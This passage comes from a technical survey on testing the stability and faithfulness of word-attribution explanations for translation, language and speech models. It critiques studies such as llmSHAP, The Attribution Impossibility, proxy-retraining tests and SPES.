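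A high ratio is not always a defect, because correct scores sometimes have to change even when the output doesn't. For example, when "My sister Maria is happy" is edited to "My friend Maria is happy", the model still translates the adjective as "contente", with the same share of 0.9 over the masculine form. But the leave-one-out score of "Maria" rises from 0 to 0.8, and its Shapley value rises from 0.4 to 0.8. Both changes are correct because "Maria" is the only gender cue left in the second sentence. A robustness test therefore can't simply require similar explanations whenever the outputs are similar.

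A fairer test uses edits that should make no difference. Dehghani and colleagues appended one token to each of ten prompts per model and compared the sets of important tokens before and after. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.62 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. If the two sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means they share about 62% of their tokens. So for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1, an edit that Dehghani and colleagues call trivial replaced more than a third of the important tokens on average. This is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that gSMILE gives stable attributions.

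The test is also very small. The paper gives only averages, but if we assume that the overlap varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.25, each average would have a standard error of 0.08, and the difference between 0.62 and 0.45 would have a standard error of about 0.11. That would be too large to support the claim that explanations of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct are more stable than those of the other two models.

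The test also lacks a control. Running gSMILE twice on each unchanged prompt would show how much overlap to expect from noise alone. An overlap of only 0.5 between those runs would mean the appended token had almost no effect, while 0.95 would mean it had a large one. Noise could explain a good part of the result for Llama 3.1, whose scores varied most between identical runs.

Reordering the documents should not change the scores either. Patel and colleagues had a language model score how well each source supports an answer, using 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources each. The scores' Jaccard overlap with human labels was 0.12 higher when those two sources came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues now shuffle the sources before every call. The model is still biased toward early positions, but the resulting error is random rather than systematic and tends to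 cancel out over many calls.

### When the model's output is random

Translation models that sample their tokens add their own noise. Teacher forcing avoids this by computing the exact probability of a fixed translation, which doesn't depend on what the model happens to generate. A user who receives only text can't do this, because each query returns one sample from many possible outputs.

*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how differing answers to the same query affect the properties that justify the Shapley value. Efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the total change, no longer holds reliably. The Shapley formula uses most subsets several times, adding their value in one place and subtracting it in another. If each use triggers a new query and the answers differ, the added and subtracted values don't cancel.

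Take "My sister Maria is happy" once more. The target function is now 1 if the sampled translation contains "contente" and 0 if it contains "content". Suppose the model writes "contente" when both cues are present or when only "Maria" is, and "content" when neither is. With "sister" alone, it happens to write "contente" on the first query and "content" on the second. The scores are

$$\phi_{\text{sister}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{Maria}} = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1.$$

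They add up to 1.5, although the total change is 1.

According to Naudot and colleagues, the symmetry and dummy properties still hold, but they apply only if the recorded values show exactly equal effects (symmetry) or exactly no effect (dummy) in every comparison. They make no claim about how likely this is. It will be rare with random output, so the guarantees offer little in practice. Even if the two cues in the example were equally strong on average, "Maria" would still get twice the score of "sister" in this run. The average scores over many runs do satisfy all three properties, because they approach the Shapley values of the expected target function.

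Storing the answer for each subset and reusing it restores efficiency and reduces the number of queries for $d$ words from about $d\,2^d$ to $2^d$. But the scores then depend on whatever the model happened to write the first time. If the stored translation for "sister" alone contains "content", then "sister" gets 0 and "Maria" gets 1. These scores add up correctly and stay the same when recomputed from the stored answers, but they misrepresent two equally strong cues. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make a model look less random than it is.

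They also consider averaging several outputs per subset, which makes the scores vary less but doesn't restore efficiency, because two separate averages for the same subset still differ. Combining the two remedies, by averaging several outputs for each subset once and storing the average, makes the scores add up exactly. The spread of the outputs also shows how much to trust the scores.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the analysis by asking gpt-4.1-mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms. Shapley values computed from stored answers agreed most consistently with those computed from fresh queries, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. But the fresh-query values are themselves random, and computing them twice would have shown how much agreement is possible.

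Averaging is not always the best use of a limited budget. Suppose a method samples $n$ altered inputs and generates $r$ outputs for each, with variance $\sigma_s^2$ from the choice of inputs and $\sigma_d^2$ from decoding. The standard error is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_d^2}{nr}}.$$

If the standard deviations between inputs and between repeated queries of the same input are both 0.3, querying 100 inputs once each gives a standard error of 0.042, whereas querying 20 inputs five times each gives 0.073. This is because repeated queries average out only the model's randomness, while new inputs also average out the variation between inputs. Repetition makes sense for leave-one-out, which has a fixed list of inputs, and for measuring how random the model is.

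#### Comparing distributions of outputs

The other response is to treat the model's randomness as the standard against which to judge a word's effect. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace a word with its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and generate many outputs for each version of the prompt. They then measure how far apart the two sets of outputs are, relative to the variation within each set. Their usual measure is the energy distance,

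$$2\,\overline{\text{dist}}(y, y') - \overline{\text{dist}}(y, y) - \overline{\text{dist}}(y', y'),$$

where the bars denote averages over pairs of outputs, $y$ from the original prompt and $y'$ from the altered one. It is near zero if the replacement makes no difference, however variable the outputs are. A significance test estimates how often random decoding alone would produce a difference this large.

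In one example, a language model gave clinical advice about a patient, and none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. The test improves on an ordinary heatmap, which would have highlighted those words anyway. However, Rauba and colleagues take the result as confirmation that the model is stable. That doesn't follow, because a test with few outputs per prompt can easily miss a real effect.

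They average the p-values over a word's neighbours, which also makes effects easier to miss. If replacing "She" with "He" gives a p-value of 0.001 and four harmless replacements give 0.5 each, the average is 0.40, which hides the effect of the one replacement that changes the gender of the translation. Reporting each replacement separately, with a correction for the number of tests, would avoid this.

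#### A judge that prefers one wording

Some instability comes from the function that scores the output, rather than from the explained model or the sampling. Patel and colleagues study a target function in which a language model reads the whole answer and grades it from 0 to 1. Two differently worded answers said that the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and named the same two memoirs as evidence, but one got a mean grade of 0.3 and the other 1.0. The standard deviation over ten runs was 0.0 for each answer, so repeating the grading would not have revealed the inconsistency between them.

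The search model wrote the first answer from four relevant sources and the second from the same kind of input with one irrelevant source added. If the difference in grades is read as a marginal effect, the irrelevant source appears to improve the answer by 0.7. A Shapley value reduces such an error because it averages over many comparisons. With six sources, as in Patel and colleagues' main tests, this comparison has a weight of 1/30 and adds about 0.02 to the source's score. A leave-one-out score rests on a single comparison, so an error in that comparison affects the score in full.

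MaxShapley breaks the answer into key points and has a language model grade how well each source supports each point. It then computes exact Shapley values from those grades without further queries, which avoids repeatedly grading whole answers. But its scores are more stable partly because they measure something different. The method never reruns the search model without a source, so its scores show which sources support the answer, and the search model may have relied on others.

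### Retraining the model

Developers regularly retrain translation models, which can change the words a model relies on. A model translating "She is happy with her job" into a language with gendered adjectives can learn to infer the gender of "happy" from either "She" or "her". Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point may produce equally good translators, one relying mainly on "She" and the other on "her", so correct explanations of the two models would differ.

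Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this observation into a theorem about rankings of correlated features. They define three properties:

- Faithful: if a feature has a higher score than another in a given model, the ranking for that model puts it first.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for all models that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one ahead of the other, with no ties.

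If, for any two features in a correlated group, there are two models that score them in opposite orders, then no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose one model gives "She" the higher score and another gives it to "her". A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say "She". If the ranking is also stable, it puts "She" first for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model has to put "her" first, so this ranking can't be faithful to both.

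The argument is valid, but it applies only if such pairs of models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they do whenever the features are interchangeable and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Either of two such features is then equally likely to rank higher. For gradient-boosted trees on a breast cancer dataset, the ranking flipped in 48% of cases. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings.

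These results don't transfer directly to translation. "She" and "her" are correlated but not interchangeable, because one is the subject of the sentence and the other modifies "job". If nearly every training run produces a model that relies on "She", the theorem rules nothing out. For neural networks in general, Caraker and colleagues claim only that the impossibility applies if training makes one feature dominant in each correlated group and chance decides which.

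The importance scores in their setup also describe a model as a whole, such as average absolute SHAP values over a dataset, whereas a local explanation concerns one sentence. The four-line argument would also work for local scores, but someone would first have to show that retrained translation models rank the same words in opposite orders. The theorem also doesn't undermine explanations of one fixed model, which is the setting of Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility result.

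Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train $M$ models and average their scores, which gives interchangeable features a tie. The number of models they recommend is

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features' scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap between models. The constant is about 1.645 squared, which corresponds to a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. With a gap of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives 68 models. That is easy for small decision trees and absurdly expensive for a translation model.

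The average also describes the training procedure, but someone asking why a translation says "contente" wants to know about the model that wrote it. That model's own scores are the right ones to use, even if the next version will have different scores.

Noisy rankings make it even harder to compare models. Rauba and colleagues found rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44 between the word scores of seven language models. They conclude that the models differ substantially in which words they respond to. But noise alone lowers such correlations. If two runs on the same model correlate at only 0.3, two models that depend on exactly the same words will also correlate at about 0.3. Rauba and colleagues did find that the correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fluctuated with few outputs per prompt and stabilized as they generated more. Running the analysis twice on each model and comparing the results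 would show how much of the remaining disagreement is due to noise.

### Whose instability it is

If the scores differ between two runs on the same model, sentence and fixed output, the difference comes from the explainer, because the model has not changed. A change in scores after an edit or retraining is worth interpreting only if it is clearly larger than the difference between two such runs.

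When the change in scores is larger, direct queries can usually show whether the model's behaviour changed too. In the example with "sister" and "friend", the leave-one-out score of "Maria" rose from 0 to 0.8. Replacing "Maria" with the gender-neutral "Camille" gives "My sister Camille is happy" and "My friend Camille is happy". If the translation keeps the feminine form in the first sentence but loses it in the second, the model depends on "Maria" only in the second. If it keeps the feminine form in both, the score of 0.8 was wrong. For two retrained models, the equivalent check is to replace "She" with "He" in one query and "her" with "his" in another, and compare how each model responds.

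Random decoding is different because the user may need to know about the variation itself. If a model translates a sentence with "contente" 60% of the time and "content" the rest, an explanation based on one output will depend on which form the model happened to produce. Fixing the random seed would make the explanation repeatable, but the next user who submits the same sentence could still get the other form. Reporting the probability of each form, and how much each source word changes it, describes the model's behavior more accurately than a repeatable explanation of one output.

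## Tests of faithfulness on translation models

Attribution scores can be perfectly repeatable and still misrepresent the model, so they must be checked against something else. Researchers have tested scores for translation models by comparing them with human word alignments, measuring how much altering high-scoring words degrades the output, training small models on those words alone, and using the scores to guide student models. These tests rank the same attribution methods differently, and scores unrelated to the model can do well on some of them.

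### Agreement with people

The alignment error rate, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used in their pronunciation test, compares attribution scores with human word alignments. The annotators mark some links as sure ($S$) and others as possible ($P$, which includes the sure ones). The tester turns the attribution scores into links too ($A$), usually by connecting each output word to its highest-scoring source word. The error rate is

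$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}.$$

For "She is happy" and "Elle est contente", the sure links would be "She"–"Elle", "is"–"est" and "happy"–"contente". A method that gets the first two right but links "contente" to "She" has an error rate of $1 - (2+2)/(3+3) = 0.33$. If the annotators had marked "She"–"contente" as a possible link because of the feminine ending, the rate would be 0.17.

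In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, Li, Liu and colleagues computed this rate for four methods:

- Prediction difference is a form of leave-one-out. It replaces a word's vector with zeros and records how far the probability of the next output word falls, keeping the prefix fixed.
- Gradient norm adds up the absolute values of the gradient with respect to a word's vector.
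- Weighted gradient multiplies that gradient by the word's vector and adds up the products, so a score can be negative.
- Attention uses the model's own attention weights.

| Method | Chinese–English, small training set (%) | Chinese–English, large (%) | German–English, large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 50.6 | 32.7 | 34.1 |
| Gradient norm | 52.9 | 49.3 | 48.1 |
| Attention | 55.0 | 42.1 | 48.7 |
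| Weighted gradient | 79.2 | 79.2 | 73.5 |

Prediction difference agreed best with the annotators on all three datasets. Attention agreed with them better than gradient norm did on the large Chinese dataset, but worse on the other two.

A low error rate doesn't establish faithfulness. In Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's planted-bias test, the model produced "tu" because of "However". No annotator would link those two words, so a method that exposed the flaw would have a higher error rate than one that missed it.

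The measure also leaves out the output words that most need explaining. Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence about a crowded airfield and delayed flights. In the English translation, the delays cause the crowding, but the annotators could not link "as a result of" to anything in the source. Between 4.7% and 9.2% of the output words in the three test sets had no link. Some of these words may come from the prefix, which the alignments also omit.

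Attention weights may faithfully explain a translation model's predictions even when they align words badly. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and Schommer (2025), in *Quantifying the Overlap*, cite an analysis by Ferrando and Costa-jussà in which attention weights aligned words badly and often fell on uninformative source tokens. According to the title of that analysis, the same weights largely explain the model's predictions.

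Asking people directly which explanation is more faithful has the same weakness. In another part of their user study, Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked the 88 practitioners to compare BERTScore-based and log-probability-based highlights of articles that DistilBart had summarized. Significantly more thought the BERTScore version better explained how the model generated the summary, and they also preferred it. But in the deletion curves for the same model and dataset, scores computed from log probabilities did well on every measure.

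A likely reason is that BERTScore compares meanings, so it tends to highlight passages that resemble the summary, which look right to readers. Readers can't tell from a highlighted article what the model would write if a passage were missing. Monteiro Paes and colleagues infer that users who receive only the model's text may sometimes get explanations as good as those available to users who have its probabilities. That holds if the goal is an explanation that people find convincing. They acknowledge that the study measured perception, and it covered only ten articles and practitioners from one company.

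### Altering the words that score highest

A tester can avoid human judgment of the explanation by altering the words that a method ranks highest and measuring how much worse the translation gets. In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) altered one to five words per sentence by deleting them, replacing their vectors with zeros, or swapping them for other words of the same part of speech. The model then translated the altered sentences freely, and the researchers measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of words the output shares with a human reference translation.

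The method He and colleagues preferred was integrated gradients, which moves from a sentence of zero vectors to the real sentence in small steps (300 here) and adds up the gradients along the way. They tested it on Chinese–English translation with a Transformer, the standard architecture since 2017. Under all three kinds of alteration, altering the words it identified lowered translation quality more than altering those identified by attention, by about one BLEU point. Integrated gradients also led in five other translation directions and on an older recurrent network, though these tests altered words only by replacing them with zero vectors.

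Altering any five words lowers BLEU substantially. Masking the five words that integrated gradients ranked highest reduced the Transformer's BLEU by 55%, or about 13 points if the starting value was the 23.57 that He and colleagues give for this model elsewhere. They report that masking random words reduced BLEU by a little over four points less, so random masking would have caused roughly two-thirds of the loss.

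#### When the explanation and the test are the same measurement

He et al. also tested a leave-one-out method they call erasure, which masks each word in turn and scores it by the resulting loss in BLEU. Erasure beat integrated gradients when one word was altered, but it could hardly have lost, because the test also masks the top-ranked word and measures the loss in BLEU. The comparison is therefore circular and gives no evidence about the merits of leave-one-out.

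When two or more words were altered, integrated gradients did better than erasure. This result is more informative because the test no longer guarantees that erasure will score best. He et al. conclude that the effects of single words don't generalize well to several words at once. Redundant cues such as "sister" and "Maria" would produce this pattern.

Circularity can be less obvious when the explanation and the test share only a baseline. Integrated gradients computes attributions relative to a sentence of zero vectors, and one of the three tests used by He and colleagues replaces words with zero vectors. That test could unfairly favor it over attention, which uses no baseline. But integrated gradients also led when the words were deleted or swapped, so the shared baseline can't be the whole explanation. Using several kinds of alteration is therefore a good precaution.

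#### Loss of quality and change of output

BLEU compares the new translation with a human reference, so the test measures whether a word matters for a good translation. This can penalize a correct explanation of an error. If the reference uses the formal "vous" and the model writes "tu" because of "However", removing "However" brings that part of the output closer to the reference. A method that ranked "However" first would then look worse than one that ranked it last. Comparing the new translation with the model's original output would fix this and would not need a reference.

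In one experiment, He and colleagues left the inputs unaltered. Human annotators marked the 553 source words that the Transformer had failed to translate in 500 sentences. An untranslated word should have contributed little to the translation, so the researchers checked whether the words each method scored lowest were the untranslated ones. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a method flags most of the untranslated words and few others. When each method flagged its lowest-scoring 15% of words, the F1 score was 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.192 for erasure and 0.119 for attention.

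This is useful evidence for integrated gradients because the labels don't depend on any attribution method or baseline. But it assumes that an untranslated word has no influence, and such a word could affect the grammar or the choice of other words. The score of 0.342 is also low in absolute terms, as He and colleagues admit.

#### The missing test of SOCRAT

He et al. describe SOCRAT as the best of the black-box methods they compare, but they did not run it. They considered it complicated to implement and used attention scores instead, arguing that the two are very similar. The few qualitative examples in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper are not enough to show that the scores are interchangeable. The experiments therefore show that integrated gradients outperform attention, but not how SOCRAT would have performed.

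### Retraining a small model on the chosen words

Masking most of a sentence produces an input unlike those the translation model was trained on. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new model, the proxy, to make predictions from only a few words. They assume that if an attribution method has found the words that led to a prediction, a suitable model should be able to make the same prediction from those words alone.

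At each output position, the method scores every source word and every prefix word for its effect on $\hat y_t$, the word to which the translation model gives the highest probability. The proxy then receives only the top $k$ words from the source and the top $k$ from the prefix. Call this set $W_k$. The ideal measure of a method would be

$$\min_{Q}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(\hat y_t \mid W_k)\big],$$

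where $Q$ ranges over all possible proxies. Since nobody can search all of them, Li and colleagues train three kinds of network on the chosen words from a training set, test them on new sentences, and keep the best. They report the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability. A perplexity of 5 means that the proxy gives the correct word a probability of one-fifth on (geometric) average.

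Suppose $k = 1$ and the model predicts "contente" after "Elle est". If a method selects "happy" and "Elle", the proxy has the meaning and the gender, so it should predict "contente" easily. If the method selects "is" and "est", almost any adjective could follow.

On a German–English dataset of 167,000 sentence pairs, with a small Transformer as the translation model and $k = 1$, the perplexity was 5.5 for prediction difference, 10.7 for gradient norm, 13.8 for attention and 119.5 for weighted gradient. These correspond to average probabilities of about 0.18, 0.09, 0.07 and 0.008. On a recurrent translation model, prediction difference and gradient norm were much closer, at 6.5 and 7.8. Attention has no score for the recurrent model, which has no attention over the prefix.

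Larger values of $k$ lowered the perplexity without changing the ranking of the methods. For every method except weighted gradient, most of the improvement came by $k = 2$. The ranking also stayed the same when Li and colleagues tested the proxies on prefixes that the translation model had generated instead of prefixes from human translations.

#### Masking without retraining

For comparison, Li and colleagues also gave the chosen words to the original translation model and masked everything else. On the small German–English dataset, the model's perplexity was 54.3 with the words chosen by prediction difference and 13,400 with those chosen by weighted gradient. The second result is worse than assigning equal probability to all 8,876 vocabulary entries, which would give a perplexity of 8,876.

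The next table gives the perplexities on three much larger datasets. The first number is from a retrained proxy and the second from masking alone.

| Method | Chinese–English | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 7.7 / 165 | 5.4 / 1,118 | 4.1 / 1,647 |
| Gradient norm | 16.5 / 435 | 15.1 / 2,828 | 11.8 / 2,810 |
| Attention | 27.3 / 336 | 17.0 / 1,862 | 41.1 / 4,271 |
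| Weighted gradient | 263.5 / 1,616 | 197.4 / 6,678 | 163.7 / 6,704 |

The two tests disagree about gradient norm and attention on the Chinese and German data. Li and colleagues trust the proxies more, with good reason. The proxies have lower perplexities, and a retrained self-attention proxy also ranked the four methods more consistently across random samples from a small Chinese–English test set. It reproduced its original ranking in at least 99.8% of samples, while masking alone reproduced its own in only 53% to 75%, depending on sample size.

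Prediction difference ranked first in both tests on every dataset. A masking test might favor this method because it computes its scores by blanking out words. The retrained proxy doesn't give it that advantage, because the proxy's input contains only real words.

#### What a dictionary could do

Retraining creates a different problem because every method scores words for their effect on "contente" specifically, so its choice of words depends on the answer the proxy has to predict. Someone with a bilingual dictionary could look up "contente", find "happy" in the source, and pass it to the proxy, which would learn to translate it back into "contente". This would work fairly well for any competent translation model, without using any information about how that model makes its predictions.

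A word aligner that never sees the translation model and a set of randomly chosen words would therefore have been valuable controls, but the comparison includes neither. The proxies and the annotators also ranked the four methods identically on two of three datasets, and this similarity to the alignment results fits this worry.

Li and colleagues themselves suggest that prediction difference may do well because it finds more regular patterns. Regular patterns are easier for a proxy to learn. On the German data, prediction difference selected 1.62 million distinct combinations of source word, prefix word and output word, compared with 2.62 million for weighted gradient. Some of that regularity probably reflects what the translation model has learned. But users of local explanations usually want a correct explanation of one odd translation, and a perplexity averaged over a whole test set can't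 show whether a method provides it.

### Guiding a student with the scores

Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) test attribution scores by using them to help another translation model. They reason that scores that capture how a trained model, the teacher, connects inputs to outputs should help an untrained student make better predictions. The teachers were Marian-MT, a standard Transformer for one language pair, and the larger multilingual model mBART. The procedure has four steps:

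1. An attribution method scores every source token for every token of the human translation, as computed by the teacher. This gives a table, or map.
2. The experimenters rescale each column of the map to run from 0 to 1.
3. They train a student from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs with their maps. The map enters the student's attention scores by addition, multiplication, averaging or complete replacement.
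4. On new sentences, the student receives the source and the map and writes a translation, which they compare with the human one.

Only one of their eight methods, Value Zeroing, is a perturbation method. It works inside the network, where attention mixes each token's value vector into the representations of other tokens. Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's representation changes.

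Multiplication generally worked best. The table gives the student's BLEU with multiplied maps in its encoder, first for Marian-MT's maps and then for mBART's.

| Map | German–English | French–English | Arabic–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 26.1 | 27.0 / 27.1 | 40.7 / 40.7 |
| Attention | 45.8 / 39.0 | 55.8 / 59.7 | 66.4 / 73.4 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 / 51.4 | 54.1 / 63.0 | 68.7 / 74.4 |
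| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 / 32.2 | 42.1 / 42.9 | 57.5 / 59.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 / 28.8 | 40.1 / 37.5 | 54.2 / 53.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 / 28.4 | 37.7 / 38.2 | 54.2 / 54.2 |
| Saliency | 33.8 / 28.4 | 37.9 / 38.0 | 54.2 / 54.5 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 / 28.2 | 37.6 / 37.5 | 54.1 / 53.7 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 / 24.9 | 33.5 / 32.7 | 48.1 / 48.3 |

Attention and Value Zeroing perform far better than the other six methods, all of which rely on gradients. GradientSHAP ranks last in every test. It averages gradients over random baselines, so its poor result is not evidence about Kernel SHAP.

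#### Maps that contain the answer

The gains are suspiciously large, with attention maps more than doubling the student's BLEU on French–English. The maps can raise BLEU this much because the experimenters compute them on the human translation, even for the test sentences, and the student's task is to reproduce that translation.

A map has one column per output token, so it reveals the length of the answer. Its high scores also show which source word each output word corresponds to, and therefore the word order. For "the red car" and "la voiture rouge", the second column has a high score for "car" and the third for "red", so the map gives the student the French order, with the noun before the adjective. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this. They call it an oracle setting, describe the maps as a kind of memory for reconstructing the target, and use the BLEU scores only to compare methods.

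But the comparison is fair only if the methods that leak more are also the more faithful ones. The group's own earlier experiments suggest otherwise. In 2025, Nourbakhsh and colleagues had tried the same idea with simpler maps that kept only the top-scoring link in each row. As a comparison, they built maps without any attribution method, linking a source token to an output token whenever both had the same part of speech. These are the BLEU scores:

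| Map | French–English | Spanish–Italian | German–English | English–Danish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 29.1 | 16.9 | 13.9 |
| Saliency | 30.0 | 29.1 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Attention | 40.0 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 38.7 |
| Value Zeroing | 40.0 | 38.4 | 23.7 | 26.4 |
| Matching parts of speech | 43.5 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

The part-of-speech maps scored higher than every attribution method on two language pairs and higher than saliency on all four, even though they contain no information about how any translation model works. An explanation can therefore score well on this test without being faithful. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because a part-of-speech map can link a word to several others, but this does little to justify the test.

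The 2026 experiments include two other controls, random maps and nearly diagonal ones. The student did slightly worse with either than with no map, so Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that useful maps must encode a meaningful alignment. That seems right, but the alignment between a sentence and its translation depends mostly on the two languages. A better control would be a map of the same sentence pair from a different teacher. If Marian-MT's map helped a student predict Marian-MT's output more than mBART's map did, the difference would have to come from something specific to Marian-MT.

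They also ran a version closer to a test of faithfulness, in which the student reproduces the teacher's own translation and the maps come from that translation. Attention and Value Zeroing again did best, raising BLEU on French–English from 53.4 to about 83. This version doesn't use the human reference, but the leak remains because the maps still depend on the text the student has to write.

#### Maps that look like attention

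The other objection is that a test that inserts maps into an attention mechanism may favor maps that resemble attention. Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined this by training a separate Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce each method's maps from the two sentences. They compared its success with the students' BLEU scores. For Marian-MT, the overlap between the true and reproduced top three source tokens correlated with BLEU at 0.88 to 0.97 across the attribution methods.

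They conclude that the student benefits from what it can imitate. This counts against using the test to measure faithfulness, because a method could score poorly if it described the teacher accurately but in a form that is hard for a Transformer to reproduce. They also found that the better maps were generally more concentrated on a few tokens. If a teacher used many source words at once, an accurate map would be spread out and might score poorly for that reason. However, each correlation is based on only eight points, one per method.

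Resemblance to attention isn't enough to raise BLEU either. mBART's attention puts most of its weight on the last source token, and adding those maps to the German–English student's attention scores lowered BLEU from 26.1 to 25.0. The part-of-speech maps did well even though they didn't come from attention. Leakage therefore seems the more serious of the two problems.

Where the map enters the student also matters. The results above come from inserting maps into the encoder's self-attention, which connects source tokens with each other. A source-to-output map fits more naturally in the cross-attention, through which the decoder reads the source. But when Nourbakhsh and colleagues inserted the maps there, most of them made the translations worse. With multiplication on French–English, attention maps reduced BLEU from 27.0 to 19.9, while integrated gradients raised it to 31.7. The researchers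 suspect that the fixed map stops matching once the student writes a different word from the human translator. Because the ranking reverses when the maps move to another part of the student, it is a poor guide to how well the maps describe the teacher.

### Why the rankings disagree

Li and colleagues ranked gradient norm above attention in every test with retrained proxies, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues ranked attention far above saliency, which is nearly the same as gradient norm. Both results can be correct because the tests use different parts of the scores. The proxy test uses only the identity of the top-ranked words, while the student test uses the whole map as weights and ignores prefix words.

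Results also depend on details of the calculation that the methods' names don't show. Weighted gradient did very badly in the proxy test and input × gradient roughly tied with saliency in the student test, yet both multiply the gradient by the word's vector. Li and colleagues add up the products with their signs, so positive and negative values can cancel, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues take the length of the resulting vector, which is never negative. The choice of layer also matters. Gradient × activation is identical to input × gradient at the first layer, but computing it at the last encoder layer instead raised BLEU on French–English from 37.6 to 42.1 with Marian-MT's maps.

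The studies hardly overlap on perturbation methods, so they do not contradict each other there. He and colleagues tested erasure, Li and colleagues tested prediction difference, and Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested Value Zeroing. All three methods alter one word at a time. The best support for any of them comes from the proxy results, where prediction difference performed best on every dataset under both masking and retraining. These experiments lacked the controls that would rule out a dictionary effect, and they date from 2020 and used models that are small by current standards.

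None of these studies tested LIME or Kernel SHAP. The closest evidence is Monteiro Paes and colleagues' deletion curves for a LIME variant on summaries. The translation models were all encoder–decoder networks trained to translate. A large language model used as a translator processes the source and its own earlier output as one continuous text. This could change how much it relies on each, so the rankings may not hold for such a model.

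Nourbakhsh and colleagues left out LIME because of the computation it requires, which is understandable given their test. Each student needs a map for all 220,000 of its training sentences. At 1,000 altered inputs per sentence, LIME would have to run the teacher 220 million times for one language pair. The proxy test has the same problem because it also needs scores for a training set. A test that alters high-scoring words needs scores only for the test sentences. For 2,000 sentences, LIME would take two million runs, which is feasible on a small translation model. The tester could compare the new translations with the model's original output instead of a human reference.

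## Speech, sequence labels and other structured outputs

A recording isn't divided into words the way written text is, so a perturbation method for speech needs its own way of dividing the input into units. Speech models usually take a spectrogram as input, which is a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency. With 80 frequency bands and a new column every 10 milliseconds, a five-second recording has 40,000 cells.

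### Hiding parts of a recording

*SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) scores every spectrogram cell for each output token of a speech recognition or speech translation model.

1. An image-processing algorithm groups neighbouring cells of similar energy into patches. It does this three times, with 400, 500 and 600 patches per second of sound, up to a limit for long recordings.
2. The method makes 20,000 altered recordings, hiding each patch with a probability of one half.
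3. For each altered recording, the model computes the probabilities of the next token, with the original prefix held fixed.
4. The target function measures how far these probabilities have moved from the original ones.
5. Each cell's score is the average of this measure over the altered recordings that lack the cell.

The measure in step 4 is the KL divergence,

$$r = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)},$$

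where $p(w)$ and $p'(w)$ are the probabilities of token $w$ given the original and the altered recording. It covers the whole vocabulary, but it is never negative, so it can't separate sounds that favour the chosen token from sounds that count against it. Suppose a model gives the Italian "curiosa" a probability of 0.6 and "curioso" 0.4. Hiding one patch lowers "curiosa" to 0.25, and hiding another raises it to 0.95. (These values are invented.) The second patch gets the higher value, 0.56 against 0.27, although it was evidence for "curioso". For a choice between two words, it is better to use the version of SPES by Conti and colleagues, which replaces the KL divergence with the target's share of the two probabilities.

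The average in step 5 is close to a quantity from game theory. For a single level of patches,

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid i \text{ hidden}] = \mathbb{E}[r] + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid i \text{ hidden}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid i \text{ present}]\big).$$

The first term is the same for every patch, and the bracketed term is the patch's Banzhaf value, which is its average effect over all sets of other patches, with each set weighted equally. Like LIME's scores for text, SPES's scores therefore mostly describe how the model behaves on inputs with about half their content missing.

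SPES hides a patch of the spectrogram by setting its cells to zero. Because the model's input is normalized, zero represents the recording's average energy rather than silence. The models were trained with a standard technique that blanks out parts of the spectrogram in the same way, so hidden patches are closer to their training data than a mask token is to that of most translation models. But that technique blanks out a few broad bands, whereas SPES removes half of the spectrogram at once.

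Silence would be a poor baseline for some sounds because it can be a cue. A short gap after the "s" in "slit", for example, can make listeners hear "split". The average is also an imperfect baseline, because a patch already close to it hardly changes when SPES hides it and so can't get a high score. *Listening with Attention* (2026) also warns that simple masking can break the continuity of speech over time.

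SPES scores the output prefix separately, using 2,000 further runs that leave the recording intact and replace the vectors of randomly chosen earlier tokens with zeros. Fucci and colleagues then put both sets of scores on a common scale. Contrary to their claim, the resulting scores can't reflect the relative importance of sound and prefix, because SPES has already standardized each set to the same mean and spread. This discards the size of the effects, so the final scores would be the same even if every effect of the prefix were a hundred times larger.

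### What the deletion tests found

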